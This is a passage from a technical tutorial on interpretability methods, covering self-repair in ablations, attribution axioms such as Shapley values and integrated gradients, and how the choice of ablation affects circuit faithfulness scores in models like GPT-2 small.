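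Removing a component doesn't change the network's weights, and the network has no separate record of what its activations should have been. A later component applies the same function before and after the ablation, so its output changes only because its input has changed. This leaves open whether that function already responds to ordinary variation in the earlier component, or responds only when the earlier component is far from its normal value.

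The four-neuron ReLU network from the section on dead neurons shows the second possibility. In that network, b₂ = ReLU(a₂ − a₁), with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2. As we lower a₁, b₂ stays at zero until a₁ falls below 2, then rises. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating. If the directions they tested worked this way, they would have seen a flat stretch followed by a rise, but they mostly saw a nearly straight line.

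The weights also support a standing connection. Counterweights and relays tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights aligned well with the core's output vector, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But this alignment predicted the directions' contributions in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific evidence about the slope.

However, a direction can have a standing response to the core without opposing it in the intact model. A negative slope means only that the direction contributes more as the core's signal weakens. One counterweight in Mistral has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so its fitted contribution is close to zero in the intact model and 0.095 at the neutral dose. Because it didn't oppose the core in the intact model, "backup" describes it rather well.

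The backup heads in the IOI circuit may also have a normal function. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. The heads also start copying if we feed them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the Name Movers usually remove this signal by copying the name first. On this account, the backups' normal function is to help the Name Movers rather than oppose them.

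The evidence therefore favours a fixed response over a special reaction to damage, at least for the directions and heads that researchers have tested. It doesn't support the claim that all self-repair is the release of an existing opposition, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out genuine gating elsewhere.

The two papers' seemingly conflicting figures for normalisation, 30% and 4.5%, can both be right because they are shares of different quantities and come from different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues audited one strong counterweight in each of three models and found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain why these neurons switched from opposition to support at large enough doses. But Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's value for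 another one instead of deleting it, and a swap need not shrink the residual stream. They say the audit doesn't carry over to ablations that delete a component, which is the kind Rushing and Nanda studied.

### What this does to a search for pathways

Ablating components one at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. This ranking separated the eight documented IOI backups from the other heads with a score of only 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main Name Movers were removed raised the score to 0.94, but this method requires knowing which heads to remove first.

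Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about searches for the main components. A search only has to determine whether each component belongs in the pathway, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be missed, especially since some get much more repair than others.

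Self-repair can also make a keep-only test misleading. If a search discards a Name Mover and keeps a backup, the backup may supply the name and the pruned model may pass. Checking which heads were active in the intact model would not reveal the substitution, because the backup was active there too but contributed a different amount to the output.

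## Which attribution axioms does ablation break?

When one component backs up another, the effects of removing each separately don't add up to the effect of removing both. Attributions should add up because they divide a model's output, or a change in it, among inputs or components. Game theorists and economists have long used axioms to state what a fair division of a joint gain or cost requires. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied such axioms to neural networks because its authors didn't trust removal tests, which can give a network inputs unlike its training data.

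### Six axioms

Let N be the set of all components, and let φᵢ be the score of component i. Let v(S) be the output when the components in S keep their activations and all others take their baseline values. Then v(N) is the intact output, and v(∅) is the output with every component at baseline.

| Axiom | Formula | Why we might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σφᵢ = v(N) − v(∅) | The scores account for the whole change, with nothing missing or counted twice |
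| Dummy (null player) | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 | A component that never makes a difference gets no credit |
| Sensitivity | If only i differs from its baseline and v(N) ≠ v(∅), then φᵢ ≠ 0 | If only one thing changed, it must be responsible |
| Linearity | φᵢ(αv + βw) = αφᵢ(v) + βφᵢ(w) | If an output is the sum of two others, so are its scores |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ | Interchangeable components get equal credit |
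| Implementation invariance | If F(x) = G(x) for every x, then φᵢ(F) = φᵢ(G) | The scores describe a function, not one way of computing it |

The names vary. Sundararajan and colleagues call the dummy axiom "Sensitivity(b)", and some later papers call it just "sensitivity".

Implementation invariance makes sense for inputs but is awkward for components. We can compute max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + b or as ReLU(b − a) + a. If a = b = 1, the ReLU unit outputs zero in both networks, so the first network passes on b and the second passes on a. Because both networks compute the same function, the axiom requires them to give a and b the same scores. But a faithful account of the computation should distinguish the two networks. For components, we can therefore apply the axiom only to the function that maps the components' activations to the output.

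### Removing one component at a time

The usual ablation score is the drop in output when we remove one component and keep the rest:

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Suppose that a = b = 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Output | Total change | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Sum of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With max, either component alone is enough to produce the output, so removing one changes nothing. With min, the output depends on both, so removing either one reduces it to zero. Completeness fails in both cases, because the scores sum to less than the output with max and more than the output with min. A pruning algorithm that discards every component with a score of zero would discard both a and b from the max network.

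The ablation score breaks only one of the six axioms, completeness, if we fix the baseline in advance and measure a plain difference in output. Sensitivity holds, but it covers only cases where a single component differs from its baseline, so it doesn't help with max.

Some kinds of ablation also break linearity, which requires the scores for two outputs to add up to the scores for their sum. Measuring the damage with KL divergence breaks it because KL divergence isn't a plain difference between outputs. Optimal ablation breaks it because the method fits its constant to preserve a particular output, and the best constant for one output is usually not the best for another.

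### Shapley values

Shapley values restore completeness by averaging a component's effect over every possible group of other components:

φᵢ = Σ [k! (d − k − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S without i, k is the number of components in S, and d is the total number of components. If we add components one by one in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. For two components, the formula reduces to

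φₐ = ½ [v({a}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({a, b}) − v({b})]

With max, a's score is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and with min it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. By symmetry, b also gets ½, so the scores add up to 1 in both cases.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity and symmetry together. Sarpong and Commey (2026) summarise the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If an output is 1 when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives everything outside the group a score of 0, and symmetry and completeness divide the 1 equally among the members. Any output v with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such outputs, so linearity determines all remaining scores. In our example, min(a, b) is an output of this kind, and max(a, b) = a + b − min(a, b), so the score of a for max(a, b) is 1 − ½ = ½.

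Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation because d components have 2ᵈ possible groups. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above about 20 components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million groups, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Exact values are practical for very small sets of components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, divides a single attention head's effect among its queries, keys and values, which takes only eight combinations. For larger sets, researchers can estimate the values by averaging over a sample of random orderings of the components. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) treats a network's units as the players in a cooperative game and ablates them in many combinations.

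Shapley values also have the off-distribution problem, because most of the groups they average over leave out many components at once. Sundararajan and colleagues warned of a similar problem with mixing an input and its baseline.

The scores also lose the distinction between max and min. Both functions receive ½ and ½, although max has a backup component and min needs both. Single removals distinguish the two cases, even though they fail completeness.

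### Interactions in GPT-2's heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the part of a removal effect that depends on the rest of the model. They treat an attention head M and its bypass B, which is everything that reaches later layers without passing through M, as two players. We can then remove the head from a normal run or restore it to a run on a counterfactual prompt:

removal effect = v({M, B}) − v({B})
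restoration effect = v({M}) − v(∅)
interaction = removal effect − restoration effect

With max, restoring a to an otherwise empty network raises the output by 1 and removing it from the full network doesn't change the output, so the interaction is −1. With min, the restoration effect is 0 and the removal effect is 1, so the interaction is +1. For two players, the Shapley value is the average of the two effects, so it splits the interaction equally between the players.

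The interaction is zero if the later computation is linear plus a constant across the four states in these formulas. Part of a ReLU network can meet this condition exactly, provided that no neuron switches on or off between those states. GELU, SiLU, softmax and normalisation are curved, so a transformer built from them is not guaranteed to meet the condition. The bound given earlier allows the interaction to grow with the distance between the two prompts' activations. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six IOI heads step by step from their normal values to their counterfactual ones, the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

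They then measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using three unrelated names in the counterfactual. Name Mover 9.9 resembles the max example. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction was −2.281, and the Shapley value for the head and its bypass would be (2.575 + 0.294)/2, or about 1.43.

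The Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads behave more like the min example, in that almost all of the effect of removing one comes from its interaction with the rest of the model. Restoring one of them alone has almost no effect, because the rest of the model is still processing a prompt in which no name repeats.

Removal and restoration therefore each miss a different part of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by each measure and looked at the top 26, because the hand-built circuit has 26 heads. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads made the top 26 by removal, but only one did by restoration. The four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by removal.

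However, a negative interaction doesn't show which other component is the backup. Three of those four heads had about the same removal effect with or without the Name Movers, so their negative interactions can't be due to the Name Movers.

Whole circuits can also fail completeness.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
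| Sum of the two drops | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads together | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the circuit in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. A keep-only test measures only the drop of 1.44, which is the effect of removing the other heads while the circuit is intact.

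Removal and restoration effects can disagree more in larger models. Their rank correlation on these IOI prompts was 0.509 in GPT-2 small but 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The disagreement was much less of a problem in transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs to serve as test cases with known circuits. The interaction was practically zero throughout 99 of 129 such models, so good results on them may be weak evidence of how a method will do on a trained model.

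Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard interactions as information about how components work together, and don't recommend eliminating them from the results. This is also a good reason to report removal and restoration effects separately instead of only averaging them.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to get complete scores. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to its actual value x and adds up the effect of each small step:

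IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the average slope along the line. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) because integrating a function's slope along a line gives its total change. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough to approximate the integral, however many inputs there were.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a score based on that slope is also zero. This breaks sensitivity, because x is the only input and changing it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integrated gradient is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

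The methods differ on the four-neuron ReLU network from earlier. Its output is y = ReLU(a₁ − a₂) + ½ ReLU(a₂ − a₁). With a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2, the total change from a baseline of zero is 1.

| Method | Score of a₁ | Score of a₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, but they disagree here because they evaluate the network at different states. The Shapley value includes the case where a₁ is absent and a₂ is present, which activates the second ReLU even though it is inactive in the intact network. Integrated gradients follows a straight line to zero, along which a₁ is always larger than a₂, so the second ReLU stays inactive. Integrated gradients therefore describes the intact computation better in this case, but in a real network the straight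 line can also pass through unnatural states.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values can be subjective. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values assign half to each. The symmetry axiom in the table requires the equal split because neither input raises the output alone. Shapley values satisfy all six axioms as stated in the table, but integrated gradients satisfies only weaker versions of two of them. Its symmetry axiom applies only if swapping the two inputs never changes the output and the inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so it doesn't apply here, where the values differ. Its dummy axiom covers only inputs that the function doesn't depend on at all.

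Integrated gradients can also be undefined. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(a, b) at a = b = 1 with a baseline of zero. The straight path from the baseline to the input runs along a = b, where the partial derivatives don't exist. If we smooth the function symmetrically around a = b, symmetry and completeness give each input half of the change in output.

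Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original argument that integrated gradients is the only suitable method of its type. They prove uniqueness under different sets of axioms, including some not in the table above, such as one about rescaling the inputs.

### A null player needs a baseline

Khakzar and colleagues' lemma that a dead ReLU neuron has a Shapley value of zero depends on the baseline also being zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on this input and its average is 0.4. Mean ablation raises the activation to 0.4, which changes the next layer's sums by 0.4 times the neuron's weights. The neuron is therefore no longer a null player, even though it is dead on this input.

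A GELU neuron with a pre-activation of −1 has an activation of −0.159, so setting it to a baseline of zero changes what it passes on. It would be a null player only if its baseline were also −0.159. With dense activations and a fixed baseline, almost no neuron's activation equals its baseline, so a complete attribution may have to divide the output among hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Counterfactual ablation restores some exact null players. In a model whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, two prompts produce identical activations at every position before the first token where they differ. Replacing one prompt's activations with the other's at those positions changes nothing, so every component there is a null player, however large its activation. These components may still be active, but they carry none of the difference between the prompts.

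Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness without a baseline, which requires the scores to add up to the output itself, is incompatible with the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity. For example, if a model outputs 5 on every input, no feature makes any difference, so the dummy axiom requires every score to be 0. But completeness without a baseline requires the scores to add up to 5. With a baseline x′, the scores only have to add up to F(x) − F(x′) = 5 − 5 = 0, so the contradiction disappears.

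Methods that seem to divide up the whole output usually have an implicit baseline. For example, the direct effects from the section on self-repair add up to a logit if we include the constant terms. Their baseline is zero, so a component gets credit even if it outputs the same vector on every input.

### Why relevance leaks in a transformer

Gradient × input is a simpler method than integrated gradients, since it uses only the slope at the actual input:

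R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) asked in *XAI for Transformers* whether relevance (R) is conserved, meaning that its total is the same before and after each layer. This is completeness applied layer by layer. Conservation holds in a ReLU network without bias terms, where doubling a layer's input doubles its output. Ali and colleagues show that it fails in LayerNorm and in attention heads.

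Normalisation fails because doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged. For LayerNorm, the exact relation is

ΣR(input) = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) × ΣR(output)

where Var is the variance of the input and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When ε is much smaller than the variance, the factor is close to zero and nearly all the relevance disappears.

The same thing happens with RMSNorm. The residual stream (3, 4) from the section on attention has a root mean square of 3.54, so its first entry after normalisation is 3/3.54 = 0.85. For this output, gradient × input gives the first entry a relevance of 0.54 and the second −0.54. The second is negative because raising that entry increases the divisor. The relevances total 0, although the output is 0.85. If we hold the divisor at 3.54, they are 0.85 and 0.

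The problem in an attention head is that tokens affect the output through both the values and the attention weights. Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 1 and −1, and each token's score is its value times a query of 1. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76.

| | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.60 |
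| Attention weights held constant | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |

Gradient × input assigns more than twice the output. The excess, 0.84, is twice the covariance between the tokens' scores and their values. Ali and colleagues derive a term of this form for attention heads in general. They expect it to be non-zero in practice because the head computes the scores from the same tokens it averages.

Their repair is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants when calculating slopes, so each of these steps becomes linear and conserves relevance. This takes only a few changes to the code. Small errors remain, probably because the learned constants in other layers also contribute to the output, and their contribution is not assigned to any input.

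To test the repair, Ali and colleagues started with an empty input, added the most relevant parts first, and measured how quickly the probability of the right class rose. The combined repair did best on all nine datasets, and most of the improvement came from the normalisation repair. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the area under the curve was 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with only the attention repair, 0.907 with only the normalisation repair and 0.908 with both. These scores support the ranking of the words, but the test begins with most words replaced by a placeholder, so it shares the weaknesses of other removal tests.

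The repair leaves unexplained where a head attends and how much the stream is rescaled. It gives the query no relevance, and it gives earlier components none for directing the head's attention. Freezing attention patterns during an ablation has the same drawback. Relevance is conserved because the method excludes part of the computation, so conservation alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### What complete scores can't guarantee

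*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods don't justify two common inferences: that increasing an input with a positive score would increase the output, and that an input with a score of zero doesn't matter.

Each function below has a single input and equals 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 2, so completeness requires the input's score to be 1 in every case.

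| Function | Score at x = 2 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 1) | 1 | Output rises |
| min(x, 1) | 1 | No change |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 1 | Output falls |

The score describes the whole change from the baseline to the input, which may differ from how the function behaves near the input. We can't fix this by requiring a score of zero wherever an input has no local effect, because that requirement also contradicts completeness, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau show. For example, the second function is flat around x = 2, but completeness requires a score of 1 there.

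The theorem generalises the table. Someone wants to know which of two ways a model behaves as one input varies within some distance of its actual value, and decides by looking only at the scores. Under the following conditions, the guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, so the guarantee is no better than guessing:

- The attribution method is complete and linear.
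- The input can vary continuously, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The proof changes the function outside the range to give the score any desired value, much as the three functions above go from 0 to 1 in different ways.

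This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, could be used to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Both methods were close to guessing in almost all cases. Slopes and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

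We can avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming enough about the model to exclude the problematic functions. If the model is linear, for instance, the scores are a reliable guide. We can also ask only about sufficiently small changes, for which slopes are reliable in any differentiable model.

The other way is to ask the model directly by running it on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, n random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

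1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs would need about 20,000.

An ablation is a direct query of this kind. It shows what the model does when a component takes a particular value, and that result is correct even though the effects don't add up. But it is a mistake to treat the effect as the component's share of the output. A complete set of shares also needn't predict the result of any ablation. This fits Leemann and colleagues' proof that fixed token scores can't predict how a transformer responds to deletions of every size. Bilodeau and colleagues studied inputs rather than components, but their argument also applies to activations if the rest of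 the network is flexible enough.

### The axioms leave the baseline open

Sarpong and Commey use a simple example to show how attributions depend on the baseline. Let f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input. From a baseline of (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Transformers contain many such products. An attention head multiplies weights by values, and a gated neuron multiplies SiLU(g) by u, so the gate's credit depends on the baseline we choose for each factor.

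Shapley values give the same scores as integrated gradients from each of these baselines, so both answers satisfy all six axioms. The axioms take the baseline as given, so Sundararajan and colleagues add practical advice for choosing one. They recommend a baseline where the output is near zero and the input carries no signal, such as a black image. An adversarial image can also produce a near-zero output, but the scores would then partly explain the adversarial pattern. For text they use a vector of zeros, which worked well for them even though it doesn't correspond to any real word.

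It is harder to choose a neutral baseline inside a transformer, where zero may be far from anything a component normally outputs and there may be no activation that means "no signal". The choice depends on what we want to explain, and we might compare a head with zero, with its average activation or with its activation on a prompt without a repeated name. The axioms can show that a set of scores counts an effect twice or leaves part of it out.

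## Does a high faithfulness score pick out the right circuit?

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, both in search algorithms and when deciding which circuit to present as the explanation. This works only if good circuits score higher than worse ones. But the score depends on how the experimenter runs the test as well as on the circuit.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues gave the first systematic warning about this in 2024. They kept published circuits fixed and varied the test. An experimenter has to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to overwrite whole components or single connections, which baseline to use, and at which token positions to apply it. The experimenter must also choose whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to overwrite the circuit or everything else.

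Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, which keeps every connection between the remaining heads, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose from near the original 87% to well over 100%. Under the test that best matches the original hypothesis, then, the ablated network favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, while computing the mean over more prompts raised it.

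The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4.5 and 1.5. If we average first, as Wang and colleagues did, the score is 3/3.5, or 86%. If we divide first, the two prompts score 75% and 150%, which averages 112.5%. On the real prompts, dividing first also gave much higher scores. Scores for individual prompts varied enormously, with a few above 10,000%, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. An average of 87% can therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others. Reporting the spread across prompts reveals this without further experiments.

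The largest change came from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With every component set to its mean, the model picked the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. The circuit did far better with mean ablation. With resampling, both had 0% accuracy because the replacement activations always came from an athlete who plays a different sport, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute their claim.

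Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. One of their examples is a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far were "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information but zeroing destroys it, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms that rely on resampling against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and the algorithms seemed to recover it imperfectly. Once Miller and colleagues used the circuit that resampling requires, and adapted two of the algorithms to ablate connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

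On this view, two scores for the same circuit may differ because they measure different things. That is a reasonable explanation for much of the variation, but a score could still be higher for the circuit that is worse by the standard it is meant to measure. To check this, we need another way of telling which circuit is better.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither could score higher just by keeping more of the model. They used four tasks with published circuits in language models: IOI, the year-completion task described earlier, completing a Python function's documentation, and spelling out acronyms. They also used ten small transformers from InterpBench, a benchmark of models with known mechanisms.

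For each circuit S they calculated two numbers:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence from the full model's predictions), on 100 prompts
Q(S) = share of answers that match the full model's, on 100 other prompts

F is the faithfulness score. Q measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on prompts that played no part in the score. (For the year task, Q is the share of answers that are later than the starting year.) The score misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W if

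Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

The circuits came from four search algorithms. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times per task and compared circuits that the same algorithm found for the same task. In the table, the loss is how many percentage points lower Q is for the circuit with the better faithfulness score.

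| Ablation used for F | Misranked pairs, language-model tasks | Median loss | Losses of 5 points or more | Misranked pairs, known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 18.0% | 0.67 | 36 of 959 | 8.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 1.00 | 136 of 1,467 | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 1.67 | 506 of 2,192 | 28.9% |

On the language-model tasks, about 15% of the pairs had equal values of Q, so those pairs can't count as misranked. Random guessing would therefore misrank about 42% of all pairs, and the score under zero ablation was barely better. Changing the formula for the score made little difference. Under resampling, a score based on logit differences misranked 16.4% of the pairs, and one based on probabilities misranked 17.6%.

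But most of the mistakes under resampling were tiny. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with three different replacements, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. A new set of prompts could easily reverse many of these differences. Losses of at least 5 points occurred in fewer than 1% of all pairs under resampling, but in nearly 10% under zero ablation.

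F and Q also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first has the wrong top answer but a KL divergence of only 0.0008, while the second has the right top answer but a divergence of 0.80. The first circuit therefore scores better on F and the second on Q. F arguably gives the better ranking here, since the full model gave the two names nearly equal probabilities. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree. Some of the 18.0% must come from cases like this.

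### The yardstick is an ablation too

A more serious objection is that Geng and colleagues measure Q under resampling, so the rise from 18.0% to 41.2% shows only that zero ablation and resampling give different results. Someone who trusted zero ablation could measure Q with zeros and might conclude that resampling was the faulty method.

Some evidence suggests that Q tracks the real mechanism. The known circuits in the ten InterpBench models matched 97 to 100% of the full models' answers, and the published IOI circuit matched 99%. When Geng and colleagues swapped a fifth of the IOI circuit's connections for randomly chosen ones, it matched only 66% on average. But the published circuit for Python documentation matched only 34% of the answers. Three of the four algorithms found circuits that did better on average, so Q is a doubtful guide to which circuit is right for that task.

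Models with known mechanisms avoid the objection because we know which circuit is right without using Q. The real circuit in one of them has 111 connections. Geng and colleagues made 30 altered versions of it, each with 83 of these connections swapped for others. Under zero ablation, all 30 scored better than the real circuit, even though they matched only about 11% of the model's answers on average. Under mean ablation and resampling, none did. Zero ablation was plainly wrong in this model, and running the test with a second baseline would have exposed the mistake.

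No ablation baseline was the worst in every test. When the published IOI circuit was compared with altered versions of it, the faithfulness score misranked 33.9% of the pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation. This is a good reason to run several baselines instead of looking for the safest one. The case against resampling is weaker because it rests mostly on small differences in Q.

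### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion, their term for the change in the inputs that the retained components receive. If one circuit depends more than another on the replaced inputs, it may score lower for that reason.

Suppose a model computes

y = ReLU(s + c − 5) + 0.2s

where s varies with the input and c is 5 on every input. When s = 2, the first term is 2, the second is 0.4, and y is 2.4. Circuit A keeps the first term and circuit B keeps the second. Neither includes the component that supplies c, and everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

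| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| c set to zero | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| c restored to 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

When c is set to zero, B gets a higher faithfulness score than A, even though A contains the term that contributes most to the output. Restoring c gives A the higher score, although neither circuit has changed.

Geng and colleagues ran this kind of restoration on 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a loss of at least 0.5 points. Half of the misrankings came from resampling, and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation. For each pair, they restored the intact model's values at some of the excluded connections and recalculated F. They tried up to 50 random selections, ranging from about 80% of the eligible places down to about 5%. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made the better circuit rank higher on both sets of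 prompts. In 60 pairs, a selection at the 5% level was enough, which typically meant restoring the inputs of a single component. Restoration worked in 49 of the 50 resampling cases, so taking replacement values from real prompts doesn't prevent the problem.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because a ranking has many chances to flip in 50 attempts. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. It would help to run the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If those rankings flipped just as easily, the experiment would show that the rankings are fragile, but not that the intact values correct them. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, the restored values may also contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself. The test does show that the replacements can determine which of two circuits ranks higher.

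### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

A circuit can also get a high score by doing the task better than the model does. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues separated the prompts that the full model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Correct agreement is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on the first group, and error agreement is how often it does so on the second.

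GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts without reproducing any of its errors. The table shows the normalised faithfulness score and both kinds of agreement. Edge Pruning is another algorithm that learns which connections to keep. The resampled activations came from prompts with the same template and three different names.

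| IOI circuit | Ablation | Score | Correct agreement (%) | Error agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5 | 15.2 |
| | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3 | 11.8 |
| | Resample | 0.887 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1 | 41.7 |
| | Resample | 0.905 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3 | 11.4 |
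| | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

Under mean ablation, these circuits reproduced 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-built circuit had a nearly perfect faithfulness score of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. The test allows only two answers, so the circuit gave the right name in the other 84.8% of cases where the model was wrong.

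The three algorithms searched for circuits that matched the full model's probabilities, so their objective didn't favour right answers. But the full model errs on less than 1% of IOI prompts, so its errors hardly affect an average. Rarity doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce errors less well, though. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the examples used in the search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

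Switching the hand-built circuit from mean ablation to resampling lowers its faithfulness score from 0.956 to 0.644, even though its error agreement with the model improves from 15.2% to 40.6%. Part of that improvement is illusory, because under resampling the circuit also gives the wrong name on 8.8% of the prompts that the model gets right.

### Do close decisions explain the gap?

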